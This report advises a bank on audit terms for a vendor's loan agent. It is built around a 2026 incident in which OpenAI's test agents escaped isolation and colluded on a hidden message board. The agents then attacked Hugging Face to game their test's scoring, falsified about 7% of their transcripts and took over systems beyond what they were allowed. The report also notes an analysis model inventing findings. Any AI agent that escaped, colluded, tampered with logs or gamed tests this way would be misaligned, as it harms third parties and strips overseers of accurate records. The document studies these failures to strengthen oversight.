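A bank can borrow some existing wording. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This helps readers judge the redactions without revealing secrets. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It tests versions as close as possible to those developers will release, with the same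 tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, even when the public gets a shorter version.

For the loan agent, the bank should ask for at least these terms:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The verifier has access to named systems, logs and records for a fixed period, and the vendor can't end it because of a finding | Otherwise, the vendor can punish bad news by stopping the work |
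| The verifier tests the version that customers use, with the same settings | A result for a specially prepared version may not apply to the bank's |
| The vendor lists everything it withholds and gives a reason for each item | Readers need to know which conclusions rest on incomplete evidence |
| The verifier chooses whom to interview, and any employee can approach it in private | The vendor may not offer the people who know about a fault |
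| The vendor puts in writing what staff may share, and can't punish anyone who follows those rules | Staff who don't know the limits will say less than they could |
| The vendor can redact only trade secrets, security details and personal data, within ten working days | An open-ended right to redact or delay amounts to a veto |
| Someone outside both companies settles disputes over redactions | The vendor shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as secret |
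| The report marks each redaction and explains its effect on the conclusions | Readers could otherwise mistake a deletion for a lack of problems |
| The verifier publishes its conclusions without the vendor's approval, and can report any refusal to confirm what staff said | The vendor could otherwise suppress a finding or hide that one exists |
| The bank and its supervisor receive the full report in confidence | They have to act on the findings, and secrecy towards the public needn't stop them |
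| The verifier discloses its ties to the vendor and has no other significant business with it | Future sales can influence a report as much as a fee can |
| The findings lapse after specified changes, such as a new model | An accurate report can become misleading within days |

The vendor should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, as long as the verifier decides whether to accept each correction. The vendor will probably resist private interviews with staff most strongly, because it can't predict what they will say. If it insists on choosing the interviewees, the verifier should at least report how many people it asked to interview and how many the vendor refused.

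## Investigating an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

After an incident, investigators can use only the records that exist, and the company with the most to lose often holds most of them. The best-documented case so far involves agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. OpenAI, the victim and an outside team each published an account, so a buyer can compare what each could establish.

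OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards turned off to measure what its models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the agents to do this, and they were trying to cheat on the test. They obtained credentials, source code and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own.

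### Three records of the same attack

Hugging Face couldn't see into OpenAI's systems. Much of its evidence came from a third party's sandbox, an isolated computer for running code, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox and matched them with its own. It published the results on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the report's summary, which describes about 17,600 recovered actions. The agents probably took more actions than that, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs.

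OpenAI's technical report covers a much longer period and draws on the company's own logs, test runs and training records. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. Their investigation was separate from the summer pilot in which the same two organisations examined OpenAI's monitoring system.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
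| Published | 27 July | 26 August | 26 August |
| Who held the data | Hugging Face, after retrieving part of it from the outside sandbox | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Scope | The attack on its own systems | The attack, earlier warning signs, training, and damage to OpenAI's systems | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour |
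| Access | About 17,600 actions and its own platform logs | Its own systems and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Main addition | The effect on its customers | Warning signs from May onwards | How many agents took part, and why they joined in |

Hugging Face found that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared related to the test. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face was better placed than METR or OpenAI to judge the harm to its customers.

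The gaps are easier to see by question:

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do in Hugging Face's systems? | Answered | Answered | Partly, relying on the two companies for some technical details |
| Why did they do it? | Inferred from their actions | Answered | Answered from their messages and reasoning |
| How did the behaviour develop in training? | No access | Answered | Out of scope |
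| What did they do to OpenAI's systems after 13 July? | No access | Answered | Out of scope |
| Why did staff let tests continue after earlier alerts? | No access | Partly answered | Out of scope |

Only OpenAI has described the training and the later attack on its own systems, and no account fully explains the decisions of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI is therefore the only source of answers to the questions that bear most on its responsibility.

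### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many already had an answer to their task but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcript and reject an answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted that answer days earlier. An agent looking for solutions and one looking for scoring details might search the same datasets, so it is hard to tell them apart from a log of commands alone. This is a good reason to keep an agent's messages and reasoning, even though written reasoning is limited evidence of why a model acted.

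Hugging Face's summary also refers to a single agent, but METR found about 700. The difference is probably because much of the agents' activity reached Hugging Face through the same base.

The reports differ more seriously over tampering with the transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log, but METR guessed that a grader would have used transcripts like those METR received. Neither report resolves this, although OpenAI's plan to prevent another incident relies heavily on its monitors.

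METR's and OpenAI's accounts agree closely on timing. METR estimated that agents found working credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and first ran their own commands there at about 16:00 that day. OpenAI's times for these events are 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. Both sets of times come largely from OpenAI's records, so their agreement is better evidence for METR's method than for the accuracy of those records.

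The accounts aren't fully independent. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI to explain how the agents had escaped their test environment, and OpenAI's report drew on METR's work. By 29 July, OpenAI was also working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events (OpenAI, 2026). According to the technical report, OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike to assist OpenAI's lawyers, so this work doesn't amount to a published independent investigation.

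SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes a smaller record that neither company selected. A threat-intelligence firm's monitoring system listed 544 files that the agents left in two public repositories and retrieved 510 of them. The files cover less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours, and the firm has a commercial interest in publicising its work. Investigators could still use the files to check the companies' accounts of those hours.

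### How METR's evidence grew

METR's report would have been much less reliable if the investigation had ended on schedule. OpenAI and METR had planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What METR learned about its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | It couldn't draw confident conclusions; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
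| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | They contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | They covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board |

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR took a random sample of messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

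METR had already asked for broader data on 3 August. It offered to proceed without the data if the report described the gap, and OpenAI initially chose that option because collecting everything would take much longer. For the third visit, OpenAI instead used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. METR discovered the falsified entries only during that visit.

METR then repeated its test on the larger set. Of 100 random messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and six more to an agent in the set. It couldn't find the source of the last one. Let p be the share of messages that came from agents outside the set. The chance of finding no more than one such message in a sample of 100 is:

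(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹

This equals 5% when p is about 4.7%. If METR matched the messages correctly, the sample therefore supports its estimate that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

The test wouldn't reveal agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. A stronger version would be to pick actions at random from Hugging Face's record, which OpenAI didn't control, and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

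### What METR still couldn't establish

OpenAI limited the scope of METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because, by its account, a model first gained administrator access to the shared system that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. This period excluded the agents' first message board, in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR also saw only one transcript from before 6 July and no board activity between 26 June and 6 July. In practice, its evidence covered about one of the two and a half weeks in scope.

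The records from that week also had gaps. Most transcripts lacked small fragments, often because the agent's computer had reset. Agents had also communicated through other channels. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over the underlying system that they could have edited the messages. METR saw no sign that they had done so but couldn't rule it out.

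The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw the clock at times t_a and t_b, n steps apart, METR's estimate for step k was:

t_k = t_a + (k/n)(t_b − t_a)

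Suppose an agent's transcript contains the times 10:00 and 10:30, with 60 steps between them. METR's method would space the steps evenly and put step 20 at 10:10. But if the first step took 20 minutes and the others shared the remaining ten equally, step 20 would have happened at about 10:23. METR checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate in most cases. In the loan example, though, a 13-minute error could reverse the apparent order of an officer's approval in the bank's system and a decline letter in the agent's transcript. Recording a time for every action would avoid the problem.

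METR also had too much material to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages and made some serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, invented differences between two datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out. The researchers checked samples by hand but had no time to read much of the output from some searches. AI models missed many altered records in Dai and colleagues' tests, so the share of falsified transcripts may well be above 7%.

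OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

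METR admitted that worry about future invitations influenced its drafting. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher, though this doesn't make any particular finding wrong. A law requiring companies to admit investigators after a serious incident would reduce the problem, because a company couldn't respond to a critical report by refusing the next investigation.

### METR's proposal for finding the cause

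The day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a proposal for independent investigations of why agents misbehave. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in that proposal. These six cover which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, their reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration.

The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
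- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it

An investigator needs the training history to find the root cause. Without it, METR could explain how the attack spread but not why these models tended to join it. OpenAI's own report describes models earning rewards for getting around restrictions, and finds that this behaviour increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. These admissions are useful, but METR didn't check them.

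The seventh question, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed. METR found that it had, partly because many tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The question was reasonable, but its answer draws attention to the test's design, while the questions about training were out of scope.

### The warnings OpenAI had already recorded

OpenAI's own systems and staff had noticed trouble well before the attack. Its technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe these signs:

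| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
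| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared system | OpenAI rebuilt the system, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |

Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. The staff who responded to that alert had identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders dealing with the outage didn't know it existed. OpenAI already had the information, so better logging wouldn't have fixed this. Nobody was required to pass the information on or to stop the tests because of it.

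### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their instructions. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI accepts that some early signs could have triggered a faster response, but says this is clearer in hindsight. It also says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

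That explanation is plausible for the June alert, since agents probing a network during a hacking test may appear to be doing their job. It is less convincing for July, because by then staff knew that agents had taken control of a shared system, and OpenAI restarted the tests after repairing only the weaknesses it had found.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence about how the monitoring would handle a different attack, because OpenAI made the estimate itself and had already used the incident to improve the monitoring. Staff had received alerts in June and July without stopping the attack, so another alert might not have stopped it either.

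A new response rule seems more useful. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Staff would therefore need a reason to continue a test, rather than a reason to stop it as they did in June. The rule could still fail if staff are too quick to call alerts false, so an outsider should review a sample of those decisions.

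Critics wanted OpenAI to disclose more and face consequences. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the investigation was still under way. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details for others to study and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that after Hugging Face's first disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, unaware that its own agents were responsible.

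Schneier on Security asks why the US government hasn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control and led to its author's conviction. But Morris deliberately released his program onto the internet, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off it, so intent would probably be harder to prove. Still, the critics are right that an accidental attack can do as much damage as a deliberate one, and that OpenAI had more warning than it first disclosed.

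OpenAI's August report met some of their demands. It revealed facts that no outsider could have found, including the advice not to stop the June test. It didn't explain the reasoning behind that advice, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signs.

### The crash data that Tesla said it didn't have

METR had to accept several statements from OpenAI about which records existed and how the company had collected them. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a car crash, shows why investigators should test such statements when they can.

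In 2019 a Tesla whose driver was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuit asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded around the crash, and Tesla said it didn't have it. An expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered the data from the car's computer and found signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held the data, but denied hiding it deliberately.

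In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and made it liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The jury was deciding whether Tesla was responsible for the crash, so the verdict doesn't establish that Tesla concealed evidence. But the plaintiffs got the data only because they could examine the car. A bank whose agent runs entirely on the vendor's platform has nothing comparable to examine unless it has been exporting the logs.

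### Investigating the loan agent

When the declined applicant complains, the bank should freeze the records before anyone repairs the agent, because repairs can destroy evidence. OpenAI's rebuild in July cleared the live message board, although OpenAI reports that it had preserved the old system's storage. The bank should suspend deletion and copy the vendor's log, the bank's own records, and the agent's version and settings. It should also copy alerts and staff messages about the agent, since the hardest question may be why nobody acted on a warning. The bank can lodge fingerprints of its copies with a witness the same day.

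Next, the bank should collect copies from other parties, starting with the credit bureau and the income service. It should ask quickly, because they may delete their records sooner than the vendor does. For about a day, OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack without knowing their cases were connected. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped connect the cases.

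Someone other than the vendor should decide which dates and questions the investigation covers. The period should start before the first known sign of trouble and end after the repair. For the loan agent, it might start with the last change of model rather than the day the agent declined the applicant. The investigator should ask for every record that matches a simple rule, such as all declines in that period, instead of accepting examples the vendor picked. The investigator also needs the right to extend the work. A contract that fixes the topic and lasts only a few weeks, like some of OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators, could end before anyone discovers that most of the evidence is missing.

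If the bank hasn't been reconciling its decline letters with the vendor's log each month, it can copy METR's completeness test. It could choose 100 letters at random from its loan system and look for each one in the vendor's log. If it found all 100, the log would be unlikely to be missing more than about 3% of declines. The test would take a day or two of staff time.

A person can probably read the whole record for one complaint. If the bank suspects thousands of wrong declines, it may need help from an AI model, preferably one from a company with no connection to the agent. The bank should choose and test that model in advance. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models refused to analyse the company's attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2,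 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. A person should still check a random sample of the model's findings, including records in which it found nothing wrong.

The final report should state what is missing. It should estimate how much activity the records cover, mark times that investigators had to reconstruct, list redactions and identify statements that nobody could verify. If the income service's response is missing, for example, the report should state that the vendor said it had no copy and describe where else the investigators looked.
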